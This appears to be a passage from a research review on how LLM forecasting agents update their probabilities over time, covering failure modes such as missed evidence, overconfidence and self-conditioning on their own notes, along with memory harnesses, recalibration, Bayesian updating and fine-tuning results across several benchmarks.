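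In its first run, Opus 4.6 made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, none of which mentioned the summit or the climate. It missed the summit and forecast 30%. In the second run, a broader search turned up the summit, but Opus 4.6 gave it too little weight and forecast only 35%. A more accurate system that Liptay and colleagues built forecast 70%.

An agent can also read relevant evidence and then fail to use it in its forecast. Opus 4.6 put the chance of a new national strike by Nigerian university lecturers at 72%. The union's president had threatened a strike, but had also said the union would meet first to decide. The agent noted this condition during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. No new strike took place. A list of the articles the agent had opened would not have shown this mistake, so researchers need to read the reasoning too.

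The expert reviewers found other errors that could keep a curve flat. Opus 4.6 sometimes relied on a past pattern after the conditions behind it had changed. It also sometimes reached a good forecast in its reasoning and then gave a more cautious one. Wang and colleagues found that several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date circulating on social media, than to a newer official statement. In another case, models applied one coin's production timeline to a question about another.

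To confirm which failure occurred, researchers can put the key article into the prompt. If the agent's forecast then moves about as far as other forecasters' did after reading the article, the agent had failed to find it. If the forecast barely moves, the agent is giving the evidence too little weight. The key article is much easier to identify in hindsight, so somebody who doesn't know the outcome should choose it.

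Before asking for a forecast, researchers can also ask the agent whether an old note still holds. *STALE* (2026) tests separately whether an agent notices that a memory is out of date and whether it acts on the new situation. It uses 400 scenarios in which a later event invalidates an earlier memory without directly contradicting it. A report that a candidate has taken a job abroad, for example, would invalidate a note about the candidate's campaign in this way.

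### Why forecasts get worse

When the skill score falls and accuracy holds steady, the agent has probably become too confident. Qwen3.6 Plus kept reinforcing its existing forecasts in this way, and GPT-5.5 did so when it had no new articles to read. Freezing the archive is the strongest check, but it requires a new run. A check that doesn't is to see whether, before each increase in confidence, the agent had read any new article since its previous forecast. Questions with deadlines need separate treatment, because confidence in the status quo should rise as time runs out.

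#### Self-conditioning

An agent's own notes can also mislead it. Goel and colleagues saw agents in FutureSim treat explanations and lessons from their notes as facts, which they call self-conditioning. The term comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), where it has the narrower meaning that a model makes more mistakes when it can see its own earlier mistakes.

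Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. To control for the difficulty of long conversations, they also tested models on an error-free history of the same length. Large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 with the error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors increased.

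Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with the FutureSim observation, since those agents ran at their highest reasoning settings, but the results probably differ because the tasks do. In the addition task, the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers and could recalculate the total. A forecasting agent can't reread three months of news every morning, so it has to rely on its notes.

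The evidence from FutureSim is weaker than that from the addition task. Goel and colleagues noticed instances of the behaviour in the agents' records, but did not report how often it occurred or edit any notes to test its effect. Researchers could test this fairly simply by copying an agent's notes on a given day, correcting the unsupported claims in the copy, and having the agent forecast from each version. The two versions should be about the same length, so that the agent has the same amount to read.

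Memory software can itself create unsupported claims. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes systems that extract facts from conversations and turn casual, hedged remarks into confident statements with dates. "One official thinks the vote may slip to May" could become "The vote is in May". An agent that later reads only the second version cannot know there was any doubt. Comparing old notes with the articles behind them would reveal these changes.

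#### Noise and changing questions

Small random changes can also add up. Suppose an agent starts each day from yesterday's probability and adds an unjustified change with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After 40 changes, the forecast will typically be about 19 points away from where it should be, which lowers the expected skill score by about 0.036 for each answer the agent names. If the agent instead works out its forecast afresh each time, the noise doesn't accumulate. It lowers the curve by about the same amount at every point, without making it slope downwards.

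The forecasts contain some noise. On the 200 difficult BTF-2 questions, forecasts from repeated runs of Opus 4.6 had an average standard deviation of 8 points. Goel and colleagues also found that independent runs of DeepSeek V3.2 drifted apart as the replay went on. Every run had access to the same articles, but the runs may have drifted apart because they searched for different ones or built on different notes. If the average of several runs' forecasts holds its score while the individual runs get worse, accumulated noise is probably causing the decline.

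A changing question set can also make the average fall even if no forecast gets worse. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes this problem in live tournaments, where the news, the questions and the competing bots all change between seasons. It solves this by comparing systems question by question on the same set.

### When a model's knowledge goes out of date

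*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) reports a different kind of decline. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, uses questions a language model writes from each day's news. Dai, Teehan and Ren tested models on 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. As the events became more recent, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones.

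The Daily Oracle curve falls because the models did worse on questions about later events. Each month has its own questions, and no model revises an earlier forecast, so Daily Oracle doesn't test updating.

Much of the decline probably comes from the change from remembering events to forecasting them. GPT-4's training data ends in April 2023, so it had already seen the news from 2020. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 70.6% for 2020 and 51.6% for 2024. Other models' accuracy also fell faster after their knowledge cutoffs, but GPT-4's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell more slowly after its cutoff than before.

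The decline persisted when Dai and colleagues used retrieval to give models the five most relevant articles published before each event, although sufficiently recent articles improved accuracy. Most models declined slightly even when they received the article that contained the answer, though their accuracy was then around 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of the world had become outdated.

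That is plausible, but the later questions may also have been harder. In October 2024, the researchers switched to different models for writing the questions, which could have changed their difficulty. Refusals also complicate the results because they count as wrong answers, and Mixtral-8x7B refused 14 to 28% of questions when it had no articles. The models are also old, and an agent in 2026 can search far more thoroughly than a system that receives five shortened articles.

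*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that giving newer models relevant earlier knowledge improved their forecasts of scientific events after their cutoffs, but large gaps remained. Missing background knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A model's knowledge also becomes more outdated during a three-month replay. To separate this from poor updating, researchers could give a fresh copy of the agent new questions every month, each resolving the same number of days after it is asked. If the fresh copy gets worse too, its knowledge may be ageing or the questions may be getting harder. If only the long-running agent gets worse, its notes and earlier forecasts are the more likely cause.

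### Different problems in different models

The models in FutureSim failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 improved the most clearly but often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers. Of its incorrect final forecasts, 27.4% put a probability of at least 50% on the wrong answer, and 9.1% put at least 75% on it.

GLM 5.1 was much more cautious, and only 3.7% of its incorrect forecasts put more than 50% on a wrong answer. But it made the fewest updates of the five models and ended with a negative skill score. A cautious agent can still score below zero. For example, an agent that gives five wrong answers 20% each scores −0.2. The first thing to check for GLM is how often it returned to its questions.

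Qwen3.6 Plus forecast only 36.7% of the questions, so its overall accuracy could not have exceeded that figure even if every forecast had been right. DeepSeek V4 Pro revised its forecasts on almost every question, but it often wasted probability on the answer that nothing would happen.

A curve describes how a model behaves in a particular harness with particular instructions, so GLM's curve does not show that the model generally fails to update on new evidence. GLM and Qwen both improved in the harness that Goel and colleagues modified, and Opus 4.6 was better calibrated there than in Claude Code.

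FutureSearch found a similar effect when it ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in two harnesses. The results were nearly identical on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the Brier score was 0.154 in the model developer's harness and about 0.145 in FutureSearch's own. Someone who tested only the developer's harness might have blamed the model for the weaker long-range forecasts. The overall average also misrepresented typical performance. The developer's harness did better on 51% of questions but had a worse average because its worst misses were larger.

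A curve of stated probabilities also doesn't show what the agent would do. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a remembered value had changed. In 55 of the harder cases, the agent's retrieved memory contained the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Similarly, an agent could lower its forecast that a port will reopen and still send a ship there. To test for this, researchers would have to ask the agent to make the decision as well as the forecast.

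### A worked example

Suppose a shipping company has an agent follow 100 questions for eight weeks, such as which firm will win the contract to run a port. The agent names one answer to each question. In week 1, it gives each answer a 45% probability and 40 are right, so its average skill score is 0.158. In week 8, 42 are right, but the score has fallen to 0.095.

All 100 questions are still open and the agent has answered every one from the start, so changes in the question set and missing forecasts can't explain the fall. Thirty of the questions have prediction markets, and their prices moved strongly towards the correct answers over the eight weeks, so there was new evidence to learn from.

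According to the log, the agent never returned to 40 of the questions, and it had the same 16 of them right in week 8 as in week 1. On the other 60, it went from 24 right to 26 while raising its probabilities from 45% to 80%. Its score on these 60 dropped from 0.158 to 0.053, which accounts for the entire fall in its overall score.

The researchers first require new forecasts on the 40 neglected questions, and the agent gets 24 right instead of 16, so it could find and use the evidence once it looked. For the other 60, they rerun week 8 with the same archive and number of searches but without the agent's notes. Its score rises to 0.183. It again gets 26 right but now assigns its answers a probability of only 50%, so something in the notes is inflating its confidence.

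In week 2, the agent wrote that one trade newspaper expected a firm to win the port contract. By week 5, the note listed that firm as the winner. The researchers restore the original wording of this and similar notes, then run week 8 several more times. If the probabilities fall to around 50%, the researchers have confirmed self-conditioning. If they stay near 80%, the agent may instead be anchoring on the old forecasts in the same notes.

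If the company told the agent to update more often, that would probably help with the 40 questions it neglected, but it could make the agent even more overconfident about the other 60.

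## How memory, tools and training change updating

In FutureSim, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus clearly improved only when they used the harness that Goel and colleagues built for the test. Notes, search tools, reasoning effort and extra training can also change an agent's forecasts, although a better score doesn't always mean better updating.

### The modified FutureSim harness

Goel and colleagues developed their harness by testing features on an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, with a separate set of questions from May to August 2025. They then added the features to the agents' existing harnesses.

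| Feature | How it works |
|---|---|
| Context feedback | After each tool call, the agent sees how much more text it can take in that day |
| Daily reset | The harness clears the conversation every day, so the agent has to rely on its notes |
| Structured memory | The agent saves general lessons as separate entries, which it can look up, revise or delete |
| Notes per question | The agent keeps up to 1,000 characters of evidence and reasoning on each question |
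| Forced memory phase | When the agent asks to move to the next day, it must first update its notes and then ask again |
| Update routine | The prompt ranks questions by urgency, starting with those that resolve the next day and those without a forecast |

Goel and colleagues tested only memory separately, so it is unclear which of the other features helped. The update routine also reminds agents to return to questions they haven't checked recently, so it seems likely to have helped GLM, which made the fewest updates of the five models.

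Qwen's higher accuracy may come partly from answering more questions. It left most of them unanswered in its usual harness, while the modified prompt includes a daily count of the open questions the agent has answered. But answering more questions can't explain why its skill score also improved. Its forecasts in the usual harness scored worse than making no forecast, so more forecasts of the same quality would have lowered the score.

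The instruction to revise only on specific new evidence may also have affected the results. It could stop Qwen from growing more overconfident even if Qwen got no better at interpreting the news, although the instruction alone could not raise accuracy. Adding only this instruction to the usual harness would show how much of the improvement comes from preventing unsupported revisions.

### When memory helps

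Goel and colleagues also ran three models in the modified harness without letting them write or retrieve notes, and all three did worse. Agents with notes used them to store evidence, summaries of their reasoning and lessons from resolved questions. When a search returned only weak or old evidence, these agents often kept a well-calibrated earlier forecast instead of starting again and moving too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer.

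The agents without notes could presumably still see their latest probabilities, since FutureSim lists them in its table of questions. If so, the reasons behind a forecast matter as well as the number. An agent that sees only "34%" can't tell whether that forecast already accounts for the article it is reading.

In Forecast-Dojo, memory made much less difference to accuracy. The notebook that Ye and colleagues designed holds dated facts, the source of each fact, the agent's current probabilities and its open questions. If later evidence overrides a fact, the agent marks it as superseded but doesn't delete it. This should make the agent less likely than one with looser notes to record a rumour on one date and treat it as fact on the next.

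The notebook improved (lowered) the Brier score for six of the 12 models and worsened it for the other six. The average rose slightly, from 0.625 to 0.627. Some of the six improvements, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, came with fewer unusable outputs. If the unusable outputs were on typical questions, having fewer of them explains nearly all of the improvement for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, and about a third of it for MiniMax M2.5.

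The notebook's clearer benefit was lower cost. For the five proprietary models, it cut the cost per forecast by 8–33%, with a median of 24%. The cost fell most for GPT-5.5, to an average of $3.90. The savings began with the second forecast on each event and were largest when little new evidence had appeared. The agents seem to have reused earlier findings and forecast about as well with less research. A notebook might improve accuracy if agents spent the savings on further research, but Ye and colleagues did not test this.

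The two results are compatible because losing its notes hurts an agent much more in FutureSim than in Forecast-Dojo. An agent in Forecast-Dojo works on one question at a time, so it can redo its research from scratch. In FutureSim, it has to track hundreds of questions, too many to research again every day, and remember lessons from the ones that have resolved.

The modified harness stores research notes on each question separately from general lessons drawn from past mistakes, so researchers could test which matters more by deleting each in turn while keeping the other.

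### More reasoning and more company

Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings, from none to extra high. Accuracy and skill score both improved with more reasoning, but extra high was no better than high. The largest improvement in skill score came from allowing any reasoning at all. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's skill score was extremely poor, while its accuracy fell less. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the model choose sensible probabilities, and they observed models spending much of their reasoning on choosing them.

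The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though. GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls at high effort, so some of the gain may come from extra research. Better first forecasts could also raise the final score without any change in how the agent updates. Giving every setting the same starting forecasts and number of searches would address both problems.

Other forecasters' opinions can also change an agent's forecasts. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 and showed each one the group's average forecast from the previous day. The copies' forecasts moved towards the average, whereas those of independent runs drifted apart. Overall performance was similar. The interacting copies were slightly more accurate, but this was already true on the first day, before seeing any average. Goel and colleagues suggest that telling the copies they were competing may have improved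 their first forecasts.

The paper presents the convergence as surprising because each copy's score was its own skill score minus the average skill score of the other copies, which the paper says rewards distinctive forecasts. But a copy can't change the others' current scores by changing its own forecast, so its best strategy is still to report what it believes. If it thinks the average forecast contains useful information, it should move its own forecast towards that average.

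Agents' forecasts can also converge without the group learning anything. Suppose three copies of the same model read the same archive and forecast 30%, 50% and 70%. If each moves halfway to the average, they end up at 40%, 50% and 60%, and the average is still 50%. A test of updating would count these movements as revisions even if no copy had read a new article. Researchers who let agents see one another's forecasts, or market prices, should therefore record which revisions followed new evidence.

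### An agent that rewrites its belief after each search

In Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the agent keeps a written belief and revises it as it searches. Murphy calls it the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. It is the agent whose five runs disagreed about whether WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America". It answers a yes-or-no question as follows:

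1. The agent starts at 50%, or at a market price or base rate if it has one.
2. It searches the web, opens a page or retrieves data.
3. It rewrites its belief, which consists of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It also explains why the probability changed.
4. It repeats this for up to ten steps and submits a final probability.
5. The system averages the forecasts of five independent runs.
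6. It recalibrates the average using other questions whose answers are known.

Averaging helps because the Brier score penalises large errors heavily. On a yes-or-no question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the runs minus the variance between them. For the WorldAtlas question, the average forecast was 57% and the answer was no, giving a squared error of 0.325. The variance was about 0.04, so the squared errors of the individual runs averaged about 0.365. The best run, at 28%, had a squared error of 0.078, but nobody could have known in advance which run would be best.

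The recalibration works on log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s$$

The fitted number $a$ moves all forecasts toward or away from 50%, $b$ shifts them all up or down, and $\delta_s$ adds a separate shift for each source of questions. With $a = 0.8$ and no shifts, 95% becomes 91% and 1% becomes 2.5%. Separate shifts help with sources such as a conflict database, where questions about a tenfold rise in violence almost never resolve yes. Without them, a correction for overconfidence on other sources would make accurate forecasts near zero too high.

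#### Which parts matter?

Murphy removed parts of the system and tested each version on 400 questions from ForecastBench. Half came from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the other half concerned data such as share prices. On the logarithmic scale used below, certainty in the right answer scores 100 and a forecast of 50% scores 0. The scores exclude the recalibration, and the agents did not see market prices.

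| Version | Market questions | Data questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 70.9 | 37.4 |
| No written belief | 60.2 | 26.4 |
| No web search | 55.9 | 35.2 |
| No data tools | 75.3 | 30.3 |
| All searches at once | 72.5 | 5.9 |
| One answer, no tools or search | 54.8 | 32.9 |

The written belief clearly helped on both kinds of question. Murphy concludes that removing it hurts more than removing web search, but that conclusion depends on the score used. The index used for this comparison, which is 100 minus the average gap in percentage points between forecast and outcome, fell by 5.1 without the belief and by 3.4 without search. It isn't a proper score, because an agent that thinks an event is 60% likely would get the best expected score by forecasting 100%. On the logarithmic score, which is proper, removing search hurt more than removing the belief on market questions, although the margins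 of error are wide.

Running all the searches at once did no harm on the market questions, so they don't show that an agent has to search step by step. The large loss came entirely from the data questions. A plausible explanation for both results is that models struggle as search results accumulate unless they keep a running summary. An agent that follows a question for months collects many more results, so a written belief may be even more useful to it. But Murphy's agent forecasts each question as of a single date, so the experiment doesn't test this.

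The benefit also depends on the model. In the September revision of the paper, retitled *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the written belief improved a revised version of the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4 did 0.4 points worse with it. Recalibration brought no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results support a narrower claim than the earlier conference abstract, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, which reported that the written belief, averaging and recalibration all contributed across five models.

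#### A large update without a new search result

The written beliefs let researchers see when an agent changes its mind. In the best WorldAtlas run, the agent's estimate fell from 50% to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate jumped to 65% when the agent learned that President Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% through seven steps of searching, then dropped to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast.

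Murphy attributes the last drop, of 37 points, to reasoning rather than a new search result. The agent already had signs that the site used old, static maps that somebody would have to edit by hand, but it connected these signs only when it had to commit to an answer. A drop of that size would normally require evidence that is almost five times as likely if the answer is no as it is if the answer is yes. So for several steps, the agent's stated 65% probably didn't reflect what it had already read.

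A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that the agent's last search was about the site's maps, and the system records the response to a search only at the next step, which here was the submission. Either way, researchers can't assume the latest article caused the latest update. They could check by asking the agent to reconsider its forecast several times before it opens anything new.

#### Would using Bayes' rule directly work better?

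Murphy also tried calculating the updates with Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The system turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio, weakened the ratio to avoid counting related articles several times, and multiplied the odds by it. For ratings of 8 and 5, for example, the ratio is about 1.5 before weakening and about 1.2 after.

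On 80 questions, the starting forecasts had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). The best version of this method reduced it to about 0.117, but the language model reached 0.088 when it simply revised its own probability from the same evidence. The method did worse even though Murphy had chosen the amount of weakening on these same questions, which should have favoured Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is only as accurate as the likelihood ratios it uses, and the ratings were evidently a poor way to estimate them.

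### Carrying lessons from one question to the next

An agent can also learn from outcomes how to forecast better. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a memory for this purpose. Each week, after a batch of questions resolves, the agent reanalyses them with evidence from after the outcome. It compares this analysis with its original reasoning and revises the lessons in its memory for each type of question.

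Some lessons are about what evidence to look for. For a question about an app's place in the charts, the agent might learn to check whether the app has been climbing recently, since general popularity is a weak predictor of next week's ranking. Others are about how to estimate a probability when evidence is weak, conflicting or missing. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the lessons for that type of question.

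Chang and colleagues tested two older models on questions from Prophet Arena and FutureX, another live forecasting benchmark. The table gives average Brier scores over four weeks.

| Model and questions | No memory | First lessons only | Lessons revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
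| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

The lessons helped in every case, but in three of the four rows, at least 70% of the improvement came from the first set. Weekly revision added a smaller gain. On FutureX, removing either kind of lesson worsened GPT-5-mini's score from 0.187 to about 0.206, so both kinds contributed. Lessons written by one model also improved the other's forecasts, which suggests they contain general forecasting advice, not just corrections for one model's habits.

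Surprisingly, GPT-5-mini scored better on Prophet Arena with weekly lessons (0.075) than without lessons but with access to evidence from after the outcome (0.109). Chang and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias and overconfidence in the retrospective forecasts. Another possible explanation is that similar questions return every week, so it helps a lot to know how they usually turn out. The lessons might help less with a one-off event such as a war or a change of government.

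The agents in ForecastCompass did not revise their forecasts on open questions as news arrived, so ForecastCompass tests a different kind of learning than Forecast-Dojo does. FutureSim involves both kinds, so part of a rising curve there could come from the kind ForecastCompass tests.

### Does training improve updating?

Training changes the model itself. Ye and colleagues collected records of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model researching and forecasting events from August 2025 to February 2026. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate those records (supervised fine-tuning). The training data covered 1,028 events and 3,965 forecast dates, all earlier than the 230 events used for evaluation.

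| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all events | 0.924 | 0.749 |
| Brier score, yes-or-no events | 0.704 | 0.539 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 34.8% | 42.8% |
| Tool calls per forecast | 1.4 | 3.7 |

The improvement in the overall Brier score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.139 to 0.214, so luck in the choice of events is very unlikely to explain it. But before training, the small model scored much worse than it would have by spreading probability evenly over the options, which scores about 0.771. It still picked the right answer more often than chance, so it must have been badly overconfident. After training, it did slightly better than an even spread overall, but on yes-or-no events it was still worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.5.

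The trained model also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain could come from more research. Some could also come from imitating a larger model's more cautious probabilities. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both versions the same articles and no search tools. If the trained version still forecast better, it would have learned to judge evidence or state its confidence better.

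Neither result would establish that the model updates better. Ye and colleagues ran this test without a notebook, so the model never saw or revised an earlier forecast, and they report only averages over all dates. Those averages would also improve if the model's forecasts improved equally on every date, even if it gained no more from new articles. Ye and colleagues could check this with their existing forecasts by comparing how much each version improves between an event's first date and its last.

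Even a larger gain over time wouldn't show that the updates were the right size. In the biology experiments described earlier, a trained version of Qwen3 had the best Brier score of any model but still overreacted to new results. Training that rewards accurate forecasts can succeed by improving the starting estimate, so researchers who want to train agents to update well should also measure the size of each update.
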